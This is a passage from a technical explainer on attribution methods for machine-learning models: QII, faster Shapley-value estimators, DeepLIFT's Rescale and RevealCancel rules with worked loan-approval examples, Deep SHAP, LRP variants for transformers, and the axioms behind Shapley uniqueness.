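| Influence on a gap between groups | 0.56 | 234.93 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Average influence on individual labels | 0.85 | 322.82 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| Shapley report for one person | 6.85 | 2,522.3 | 7.78 | 9.30 |

The kernel SVM, a support vector machine that compares each input with many stored examples, took about 42 minutes per Shapley report, almost 370 times as long as logistic regression. The difference comes from the time each model call takes, so reports for large neural networks could also be slow.

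QII also takes longer to compute as the number of features grows. The Adult classifier has 13, so one random order of the features takes about 13 evaluations, compared with about 10,000 for a 100 by 100 pixel image. At 1,000 images per second, averaging over 1,000 orders would take nearly three hours for a single explanation. Grouping the pixels into patches makes the calculation practical, but each patch gets only one attribution.

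Publishing influences can also reveal information about people in the data. Datta and colleagues prove that adding a very small amount of random noise makes most QII measures differentially private, which formally limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. The measure of the gap between groups needs more noise when one group is small. For a group of 271 people, the noise exceeded 0.005, their threshold for a useful result, 13% of the time.

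### Faster Shapley estimators

Shapley QII can use any general method for estimating Shapley values, because these methods require only the model's average output for each set of replaced features. The simplest method samples random orders of the features. Kernel SHAP instead uses a weighted linear regression like LIME's.

Recent estimators mainly improve on the linear model. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) allows any type of model whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute, such as a set of decision trees, and uses random sampling to correct for what the fitted model misses. Its errors were up to 11 times lower than with random orders, up to 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and up to 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, a 2025 method that picks the most informative sets for the regression.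 The typical gain may be smaller.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes OddSHAP, which uses a symmetry in the Shapley value. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their real values, and S′ is the set of all other features, then the Shapley value depends only on the odd part of v, ½[v(S) − v(S′)]. An estimator can therefore evaluate sets in complementary pairs and ignore the even part.

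In the two-input network with reference (0,0), the odd part is ½ when both inputs are present, 0 when one is present and −½ when neither is. These values are linear in the number of inputs present, although the network's outputs are not, so a linear fit to the odd part gives the exact Shapley value of ½ for each input.

The methods above fix their sampling plan in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of sets based on the results so far. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untested sets and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the pair expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most.

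ShapleyOG builds on ShaplEIG, which could take hours or days because it refits the statistical model after every evaluation. ShapleyOG refits it less often and uses only the odd part, which reduces this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 with similar accuracy. On average, it had lower errors than the best non-adaptive methods in the same total time when each model call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough. It could suit a large network with a few dozen patches or sentences as features. If the model is very fast, choosing the sets carefully may take longer than testing more of them.

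Even with better sampling, the number of model calls needed still depends on the number of features. *Adalina* (2026) derives a bound for a modified version of Kernel SHAP in which the calls needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of features. This is far better than the exponential growth of the exact formula, but a network with 10,000 inputs still needs many more calls than a model for a table with 13 columns.

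Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes FastSHAP, which trains a second model to output Shapley values directly, so that each new explanation takes one forward pass. Accuracy depends on the second model's flexibility and the amount of training data available. A user who wants to explain only a few predictions would hardly benefit, since training the second model would take longer than computing the explanations without it.

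### From random replacement to averaged gradients

In their 2016 experiments, Datta and colleagues tested QII on logistic regression, a kernel SVM, a decision tree and gradient-boosted decision trees, but not on a neural network. They left image and speech recognition to future work because the inputs in those tasks have no well-understood meaning of their own. QII is defined for any model with black-box access, including a neural network, but these experiments provide no direct evidence of how well it explains one.

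Two of the three QII authors later adapted the framework to convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, keep the quantity of interest but drop the random replacement. Their measure, distributional influence, is the average gradient over a distribution P of inputs:

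χᵢ(f, P) = E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ ], with x drawn from P.

P can be a single image, all images of one class or a whole dataset. The measure also works for units inside the network. Leino and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer into a function h that computes the layer's activations z and a function g that turns them into the output. The influence of unit j is the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x). Computing this gradient requires white-box access to the network.

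This is no longer a randomised intervention, since it replaces nothing. If P contains only real images, the method never has to run the network on an off-distribution input. Leino and colleagues value this because a network's behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable. But the measure is a sensitivity, not a contribution, so it need not add up to a difference in output, and they see no reason why it should.

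Averaging the gradient over P can also miss the effects of saturation. In the two-input network, both influences are 0 if P contains only the input (1,1). If P is spread evenly along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each influence is 1/2. This matches the result of the constant intervention at (0,0), but it requires points between the reference and the input, which may again be off-distribution.

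Leino and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, a network trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. In one example, they used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" as the quantity of interest. The most influential unit in an intermediate layer responded to the region around the car's hard top, a plausible feature for telling the two classes apart.

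They then ran a removal test on five randomly chosen classes. They switched off units in the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential, and measured how quickly the score for the predicted class fell. For comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan and colleagues that averages gradients along a line from a reference input to the actual input.

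Removing internal units lowered the score faster than removing pixels. Ranking the units by their average influence over the class worked nearly as well as ranking them separately for each image, whereas for pixels the separate rankings were clearly better. This suggests that the same units matter across many images of a class. The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because removing 1% of a layer's units is a very different intervention from removing 1% of an image's pixels.

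In another experiment, they kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class and set the rest of the layer to zero. They compared these reduced networks with the full one and with networks that kept the most active units instead. The table gives recall, the share of images of the class that each network recognised:

| Class | Full network | Most influential units | Most active units |
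|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best reduced networks used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and about 1% could be enough to match the full network. Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the higher recall did not come from assigning other images to the class.

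Some of the improvement over the full network is expected because removing units that support other classes makes the network more likely to predict the chosen class. Leino and colleagues also tried many combinations of unit numbers and kept those with the highest recall. The comparison with networks that kept the most active units is more informative, because those networks had the same advantages and still did worse in all five classes. This supports using averaged gradients to find the units a network relies on for a class, but it doesn't test how well QII's random replacements explain a single prediction.

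## How DeepLIFT passes differences back through the network

DeepLIFT runs a network on the input and on a reference, and records the activation of every unit both times. It then works backwards from the output and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features. Unlike LIME and QII, it does not need to run the network on inputs with some features replaced. However, the user needs white-box access and has to choose rules for dividing a difference at each kind of unit.

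### Differences and multipliers

For any unit with activation t, t⁰ is its activation on the reference input and Δt = t − t⁰ is its difference from the reference. The user chooses only the reference input, and running the network on that input gives the reference activations of the hidden units.

The contribution C(x → t) is the part of Δt that DeepLIFT attributes to the difference in x. Summation-to-delta requires the contributions of all the units x₁, …, xₙ that together determine t to add up to the whole difference:

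C(x₁ → t) + … + C(xₙ → t) = Δt.

When t is the output and the xᵢ are the input features, these contributions are the attributions. A negative attribution means that the feature pushed the output below its value at the reference. It doesn't mean that the feature is unimportant, according to the original DeepLIFT software's README (on the *deeplift* page of Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects). Unimportant features have attributions near zero.

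The multiplier is the contribution divided by the input difference that caused it:

m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx.

Shrikumar and colleagues compare it to a partial derivative, except that it describes a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If the units xᵢ feed a hidden layer of units yⱼ, which feeds the output z, then

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) m(yⱼ → z).

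This rule preserves summation-to-delta. If the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, then multiplying each m(xᵢ → z) by Δxᵢ and summing over i gives Σⱼ m(yⱼ → z) Δyⱼ. This sum is the hidden layer's total contribution to z, so it equals Δz if summation-to-delta holds for that layer too. DeepLIFT therefore only needs a rule for each type of unit that divides the unit's difference completely among its inputs, and the backward pass then preserves the total across the whole network.

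### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sums in a network. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, so each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and DeepLIFT attributes nothing to it.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of a single input, such as the ReLU. Because there is only one input, its contribution must be all of Δy, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. On a graph of the function, this is the slope of the line from the reference point to the actual point. When Δx is close to zero, the division becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

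With (0,0) as the reference, these two rules are enough to assign contributions to x₁ and x₂ in the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at the input (1,1), where the gradient with respect to each is 0.

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(s) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

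The multiplier at the ReLU is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The weight from x₁ to s is −1 and the weight from h to y is −1, so the chain rule gives x₁ a multiplier of (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Since x₁ differs from its reference by 1, its contribution is 1/2, and the same holds for x₂. DeepLIFT therefore attributes half of the approval to the salary and half to the guarantor, as the Shapley value does.

Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), so its output is 0 until x passes 10. Gradient × input, a common method, multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. It attributes 0 to x at x = 9.9, but at x = 10.1 it attributes 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has risen only from 0 to 0.1. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT attributes 0 to x at the first point and 0.1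 at the second.

### Inputs that cancel

Rescale can mislead when one input suppresses the effect of another. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts: x₁, the loan that the applicant's income supports, and x₂, the loan that her collateral covers. A network can compute this as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For the input (2,1) with reference (0,0), the sum inside the ReLU and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so the total contribution of x₁ is 2 − 2 = 0 and that of x₂ is 0 − (−1) = 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the whole loan to the collateral and none of it to the income, even though an applicant without income would have received nothing. At (1,2), the attributions swap. The gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients also assign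 everything to the smaller input.

The error comes from using one multiplier for two opposing effects. The input x₂ lowers the ReLU's output only because x₁ has raised the sum above zero. If x₁ were 0, the ReLU would be inactive with or without x₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule treats the two directions separately. Let Δx⁺ be the sum of all the positive terms that reach a nonlinear unit y = f(x), and Δx⁻ the sum of all the negative ones. RevealCancel measures the effect of each both before and after adding the other, and takes the average:

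Δy⁺ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) ]

Δy⁻ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) ]

The positive terms get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative terms get Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

In the loan example, Δx⁺ = 2 and Δx⁻ = −1. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 2 if added first and by 1 if added second, so the average is Δy⁺ = 1.5. The negative part changes the output by 0 if added first and by −1 if added second, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. Dividing by Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ gives multipliers of 0.75 and 0.5. The contribution of x₁ is therefore 2 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, and that of x₂ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the Shapley values, because each amount adds 0 to the loan if it is added first and 1 if it is added second.

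RevealCancel computes a Shapley value at each unit with only two players, the positive terms and the negative terms. Within each group, inputs still split the credit in proportion to the size of their terms, so the result for a whole network can differ from the true Shapley value. This happens in the approval network at the input (3,1). Either input alone is still enough for approval, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. But both inputs push the sum inside the ReLU in the same direction, so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and gives them 3/4 and 1/4, as Rescale does.

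Rescale is still preferable where small inputs to a unit are only noise. For example, a unit with f(x) = ReLU(x − 3) responds only to inputs above 3. If its reference input is 0 and it receives positive terms totalling 4 and negative terms totalling −2, its output stays at 0 and Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +0.5 and −0.5, because the positive terms alone would have activated the unit. If the unit is meant to detect a DNA pattern that is absent from the input, these contributions are noise. For DNA models, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines them. This mixture gave cleaner results in their simulation. For handwritten digits, they use RevealCancel throughout.

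### Choosing the reference and the output

A feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets an attribution of zero because its difference is zero. With an all-zero reference, this applies to every black pixel. That suits handwritten digits, but in a photograph, the black pupil of an eye could never get a nonzero attribution.

The README suggests a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the ones she does. It gives the example of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Using a blurred copy of each photograph as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the network was also responding to colour. The README also recommends checking that the network's output on the reference is what the user expects, and it calls choosing the best reference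 an open problem.

DNA has no obvious reference input. A network usually receives each position as four numbers, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. In their simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues set the reference to the background frequencies of A, C, G and T, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. An A then differs from the reference by 0.7 in its own channel and by −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 in the others. Real sequences have exactly one letter at each position, so this reference is itself an off-distribution input. Another possible reference is a shuffled copy of the sequence, which keeps the same letters but breaks up the short patterns that proteins bind to. Because a shuffle can create a pattern by accident, users average the attributions over several shuffles.

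The user also has to choose which output to explain. A classifier usually ends with a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns unbounded scores called logits into probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits, and give the example of σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid and the reference is (0,0). The output at the reference is 0.5. At (50,0) the output is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100,100) the output is again almost 1, but the two inputs share the increase, so x₁ gets only 0.25. Its attribution has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Explaining the logit instead gives x₁ attributions of 50 and 100.

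Logits also have a drawback, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises every logit by 3 therefore has no effect on the prediction, yet it would get an attribution of 3 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution across all classes, which reduces its attribution to 0 in this example.

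### Many references: Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connect DeepLIFT to a comparison with a population. They interpret the reference as the average input, E[x], and define the multipliers of each small component through its Shapley values:

m(xᵢ → f) = φᵢ(f, x) / (xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

Deep SHAP then combines these multipliers with the chain rule. It is fast because the Shapley values of a weighted sum or a single-input function are easy to compute exactly. Combining them across layers gives only an approximation, as the (3,1) example shows.

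Using the average input as the reference introduces a second approximation, because the output at the average input need not equal the average output. If the four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common in the approval network, the average input is (½,½), where the output is already 1. The applicant at (1,1) also has an output of 1, so there is no difference to explain, and each of her inputs gets 0 instead of the 1/8 it gets relative to the average output.

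The Deep SHAP software can avoid this problem by running DeepLIFT once for each of many references and averaging the attributions, which gives 1/8 in the example. When the references come from the data, Deep SHAP can therefore address the same question about one person's prediction as Shapley QII, but it takes a shortcut by using the network's weights.

Max pooling, a common operation in image networks that keeps only the largest of a group of values, needs a separate rule. Shrikumar and colleagues left the best rule as an open question. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm for finding the exact Shapley values of the maximum of M inputs in about M² steps, but according to the README, it doesn't scale well. The software instead assigns the difference to the unit that is largest for the input or the one largest for the reference.

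### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is a modified gradient calculation. In the chain rule, DeepLIFT replaces the slope f′(z) of each nonlinear function with the function's average slope between the reference and the input. It then multiplies the result by x − x⁰, the difference between the input and the reference.

The same notation describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output itself backwards instead of a difference. Each unit receives a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. A version called ε-LRP adds a tiny number ε to the denominators to avoid division by zero.

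Integrated gradients leaves the slopes alone. It averages the gradient along the line from the reference to the input and multiplies by the difference:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x⁰ + α(x − x⁰) ) dα.

| Method | Slope at each nonlinear function | Multiplied by | Attribution to each input at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | x | 0 |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | x | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ | 1/2 |
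| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the gradient averaged along the line | x − x⁰ | 1/2 |

The last column shows values for the approval network with reference (0,0). ε-LRP gives 0 because it equals gradient × input for ReLU networks, so it has the same problem with saturation. ε-LRP matches DeepLIFT with a zero reference only if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function maps 0 to 0.

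DeepLIFT takes one step where integrated gradients needs many points along the line. Ancona and colleagues found the two very close on most of their networks, but they aren't identical, because the average slope of a composition is generally not the product of the average slopes. Suppose the lender replaces the guarantor with savings, and counts savings only above 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − ReLU(x₂ − 1)).

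At (1,2), either input alone is enough for approval. DeepLIFT gives each 1/2, which is also the Shapley value. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 2/3 and x₂ 1/3 because it follows the line from (0,0) to (1,2). Along that line, x₁ raises the output from the start, x₂ has no effect until halfway, and the output reaches its maximum two-thirds of the way along. The attributions from integrated gradients therefore depend partly on which feature takes effect first as both grow together.

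Expressing DeepLIFT as a modified gradient also made it easier to implement. A programmer can override the derivative of each nonlinear function in a standard library such as TensorFlow and leave the rest of the backpropagation to the library. This works only for Rescale, since RevealCancel needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative terms at each unit.

### Why products cause trouble

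The original rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input. They have no rule for multiplying two activations that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues demonstrate the problem with

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

Both factors are 1 at the input (2,1) and 0 at the reference (0,0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The first ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2, because the value inside it rises from −1 to 1, and the second has a multiplier of 1. If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative for the product, each factor's multiplier is the other factor's value at the input, which is 1. The attributions are 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂. They add up to 2, twice the actual change, so summation-to-delta fails. Integrated gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to the actual change of 1.

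Networks that process language often multiply signals together. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step, units called gates multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of it is kept. Ancona and colleagues found that their formulation of DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on such networks, and they advised against using it on them.

The change in a product y = ab splits into three parts:

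Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb.

The first part comes from the change in a alone and the second from the change in b alone, while the third arises only because both changed. Splitting the third part equally between the factors gives multipliers of b⁰ + ½Δb for a and a⁰ + ½Δa for b, so each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values at the reference and at the input. For a product of two factors, the resulting contributions are exactly the Shapley values. In the example above, x₁ and x₂ each receive 1/2.

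If a gate's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the signal it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a difference of 2.2.

| Treatment of the product | Signal | Gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative at the input | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Gate held constant at 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Joint part split equally | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Only the equal split accounts for the whole difference. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, the Deep SHAP software uses a rule for products that makes the contributions add up to that difference, while DeepExplain, the package by Ancona and colleagues, uses the ordinary derivative. Some researchers instead treat the gate as a fixed weight and give all the credit to the signal, so their explanations can show what information got through the gate but not what opened it.

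### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Current language models are transformers, which use products throughout. A transformer represents a text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The attention weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is the number of entries in each key. The output is O = AV, the average of the values V weighted by A. The input therefore affects the output through both the values and the weights, and computing the weights involves another product, QKᵀ, and a softmax.

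Layer normalisation is another difficulty. It subtracts the average of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every feature leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient × input gives a total close to zero, however important the token is. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites a calculation by Ali and colleagues in which a constant term absorbs nearly all the relevance at this step.

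Most researchers have addressed these problems within LRP instead of DeepLIFT. In 2022, Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants, which turns both operations into weighted sums that LRP can handle. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a recent method, DAVE, that takes the same approach. The drawback, as in the gate example, is that a token that only redirects attention to other tokens gets no credit. Early implementations also skipped the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

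Achtibat and colleagues keep the constant divisor but pass relevance through the attention weights as well. Their method, AttnLRP, uses a different rule for each operation:

- For a product, each factor gets half of the relevance. In the gate example, the signal and the gate would get 1.2 each, half of the output of 2.4, because LRP measures from zero and not from a chosen reference.
- For the softmax, logit xᵢ gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is its attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight.
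- For the normalisation and for single-input functions, relevance passes through unchanged.

The softmax rule doesn't preserve the total relevance of the tokens. With logits of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first logit receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term that belongs to no token. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of a softmax's output doesn't come from the input, since it still produces equal weights when all its logits are zero.

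*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions the softmax rule for a different reason. The rule relies on the slope at the actual logits, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing one token when several logits are large but similar. In the paper's tests, holding the attention weights constant agreed better with the effect of removing single tokens, particularly in the middle and late layers, although AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or insert many tokens in order of importance. The paper also shows that splitting each product's share equally between its two factors gives different results depending on how the network groups the multiplications. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the shares are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first.

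Like DeepLIFT, AttnLRP amounts to a gradient with modified slopes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it by multiplying the input by the gradient from one adjusted backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which attaches the rules to the elementary operations that a software library records during the forward pass, so the same code can handle different architectures without a new set of rules for each.

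*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) returns to comparing two inputs. Researchers who study the internals of language models often use activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value on a second prompt and measures how the output changes. Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In the paper's experiments, RelP matched the results of activation patching better than attribution patching did, but the improvement was small for the outputs of attention layers.

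The second prompt acts as a reference. Like DeepLIFT's, the formula multiplies a difference by a coefficient, but the coefficient comes only from the original prompt. For GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, RelP uses f(z)/z, the slope from zero to the actual value, whereas DeepLIFT would use the slope between the values for the two prompts. The contributions therefore don't necessarily add up to the difference in output.

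The method closest to DeepLIFT, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026; preprint, not yet peer reviewed), explains a different type of network. VMamba is an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions and updates an internal memory at each step. *MambaLIFT* keeps the Linear and Rescale rules for most operations, but modifies the Linear rule for convolutions and splits products of two factors equally, as described above. One step in VMamba multiplies three factors that all depend on the input. For this step, *MambaLIFT* gives each factor the change it causes alone, half of each change it causes jointly with one other factor, and a third of the change that all three cause jointly. Unlike repeated halving, this doesn't depend on the order of multiplication. With a zero reference for every factor, 2 × 3 × 4 would give each factor 8, a third of 24.

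Kakati and Puhan also account for changes in the divisor in layer normalisation. Their rule treats the normalised value as the product of the centred feature and a scale, splits the change between them, and passes the scale's part back to all the features that determine it. For example, a token's two features might be 1 and −1 at the reference and 2 and −2 at the input. The normalised values are 1 and −1 both times. If a difference-based method held the divisor constant at 2, its attributions for the first normalised value would total 1/2, even though that value didn't change. Under Kakati and Puhan's rule, both features get 0.

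Transformers also use layer normalisation and multiply activations in their attention layers, so the same rules could in principle apply to them, but Kakati and Puhan tested only VMamba. They caution that attributions with the correct total do not necessarily predict what happens when someone changes part of the network.

### Cost and software

DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the input. For each reference, it also needs a forward pass to record the reference activations and a backward pass to compute the attributions. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. With 100 references, DeepLIFT needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while integrated gradients with ten points on the line from each reference to the input would need about 1,000 of each. If all inputs share one reference, DeepLIFT can compute its activations once and reuse them, but a shuffled DNA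 sequence serves as a reference for only one input. AttnLRP needs no reference and takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass.

The original DeepLIFT software has not been updated for about four years and was tested with TensorFlow 1.14, a version from 2019. Its README refers users with other architectures to Deep SHAP, DeepExplain or, for PyTorch models, Captum. None of the three includes RevealCancel. On the simple networks in the DeepLIFT paper, Deep SHAP and DeepExplain give the same results as the Rescale rule, so most people who use DeepLIFT through these packages get Rescale, which fails on the loan example.

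| Software | Rules | Products of activations | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepLIFT | Rescale and RevealCancel | No rule | Can differ for each input |
| DeepExplain | Rescale | Ordinary derivative, so the sum can be wrong | One for all inputs |
| Deep SHAP | Rescale | Rule that preserves the sum | Several per input, averaged |

The README recommends Deep SHAP for networks with gates or attention and for explanations with many references. DeepExplain is faster for many inputs with a single reference because it processes inputs in batches, while Deep SHAP handles one input at a time with all its references. For transformers, Achtibat and colleagues provide LXT, a library for AttnLRP. Its documentation describes it as under active development.

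## What has been proved about the three methods

LIME, QII and DeepLIFT compute attributions differently, but their results can all take the same form. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used this shared form to argue that only Shapley values have three properties that explanations of this form should have. Other proofs concern the values that LIME's coefficients approach, how DeepLIFT's attributions depend on the way a network is built, and the conclusions that an attribution can support.

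### Additive explanations

An additive explanation is a formula

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's attribution and φ₀ is a starting value. LIME fits this formula directly. For DeepLIFT, φ₀ is the output at the reference, and an absent feature takes its reference value. For QII's Shapley averages of one person's score, φ₀ is the average output. QII's other measures, such as the influence of a single feature on the gap between two groups, are not attributions of this kind.

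The shared form restricts very little, since any list of numbers could serve as the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee therefore add three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output f(x). If φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, this is summation-to-delta.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is already absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
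- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that adding a feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall.

They conclude that the Shapley value is the only rule with all three properties, relying on a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985.

As worded, however, the three properties aren't quite enough. For the approval network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1,1), with reference (0,0), a rule that always adds x₁ first gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The total is correct, and a feature's attribution can't fall when its effect grows in every set, so this rule has all three properties. Excluding it requires a fourth property, symmetry, which gives equal attributions to features with equal effects. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) listed symmetry as an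 axiom, but their 2017 paper calls it redundant.

QII's Shapley averages of a person's score have all the properties in the theorem, including symmetry. DeepLIFT has local accuracy and missingness but not consistency. LIME generally lacks local accuracy. In the approval network, for example, one choice of weights gave coefficients that added up to only 2/3 of the change in output.

### Kernel SHAP

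Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The regression must have no penalty, use squared errors and give each mask with s of the n features present the weight

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of different masks with s features present. The resulting method is Kernel SHAP. For four features, its weights compare with those of LIME's tabular software as follows:

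| Features present | LIME, default width | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.41 | infinite |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. In practice, the software imposes these two conditions as constraints on the regression. LIME's weights fall with distance from the original input, but Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty input as much weight as a nearly complete one. Its explanation is therefore not local in LIME's sense, although it still concerns a single prediction.

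In the approval network, the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The masks with one feature present each have weight 1/2 and an output of 1, so the regression minimises

½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)².

The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = ½, with no kernel width to choose.

The choice of weights can change the direction of an attribution as well as its size. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's usual kernel with the Shapley kernel on two decision trees. The kernels gave effects of different sizes for a tree that used 3 of 100 features, and some effects had opposite directions for a tree that used all ten of its features.

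### What the theorem leaves open

The uniqueness theorem takes the outputs for absent features as given, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi objected. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that have the same values for the features still present. This average is hard to compute, so they suggest two simplifications. If the features are independent, random values can replace the absent ones, as in QII. If the model is also linear, each absent feature can be replaced with its average value, which resembles DeepLIFT with an average input as its reference. When the assumptions fail, the three versions give different attributions, and each is the unique Shapley value for its own way of removing features.

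Covert and colleagues describe removal-based methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects. In their classification, QII and Kernel SHAP differ only in how they remove features. The uniqueness theorem determines only how to summarise the effects. Any combination of the three choices gives a usable method, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new ones.

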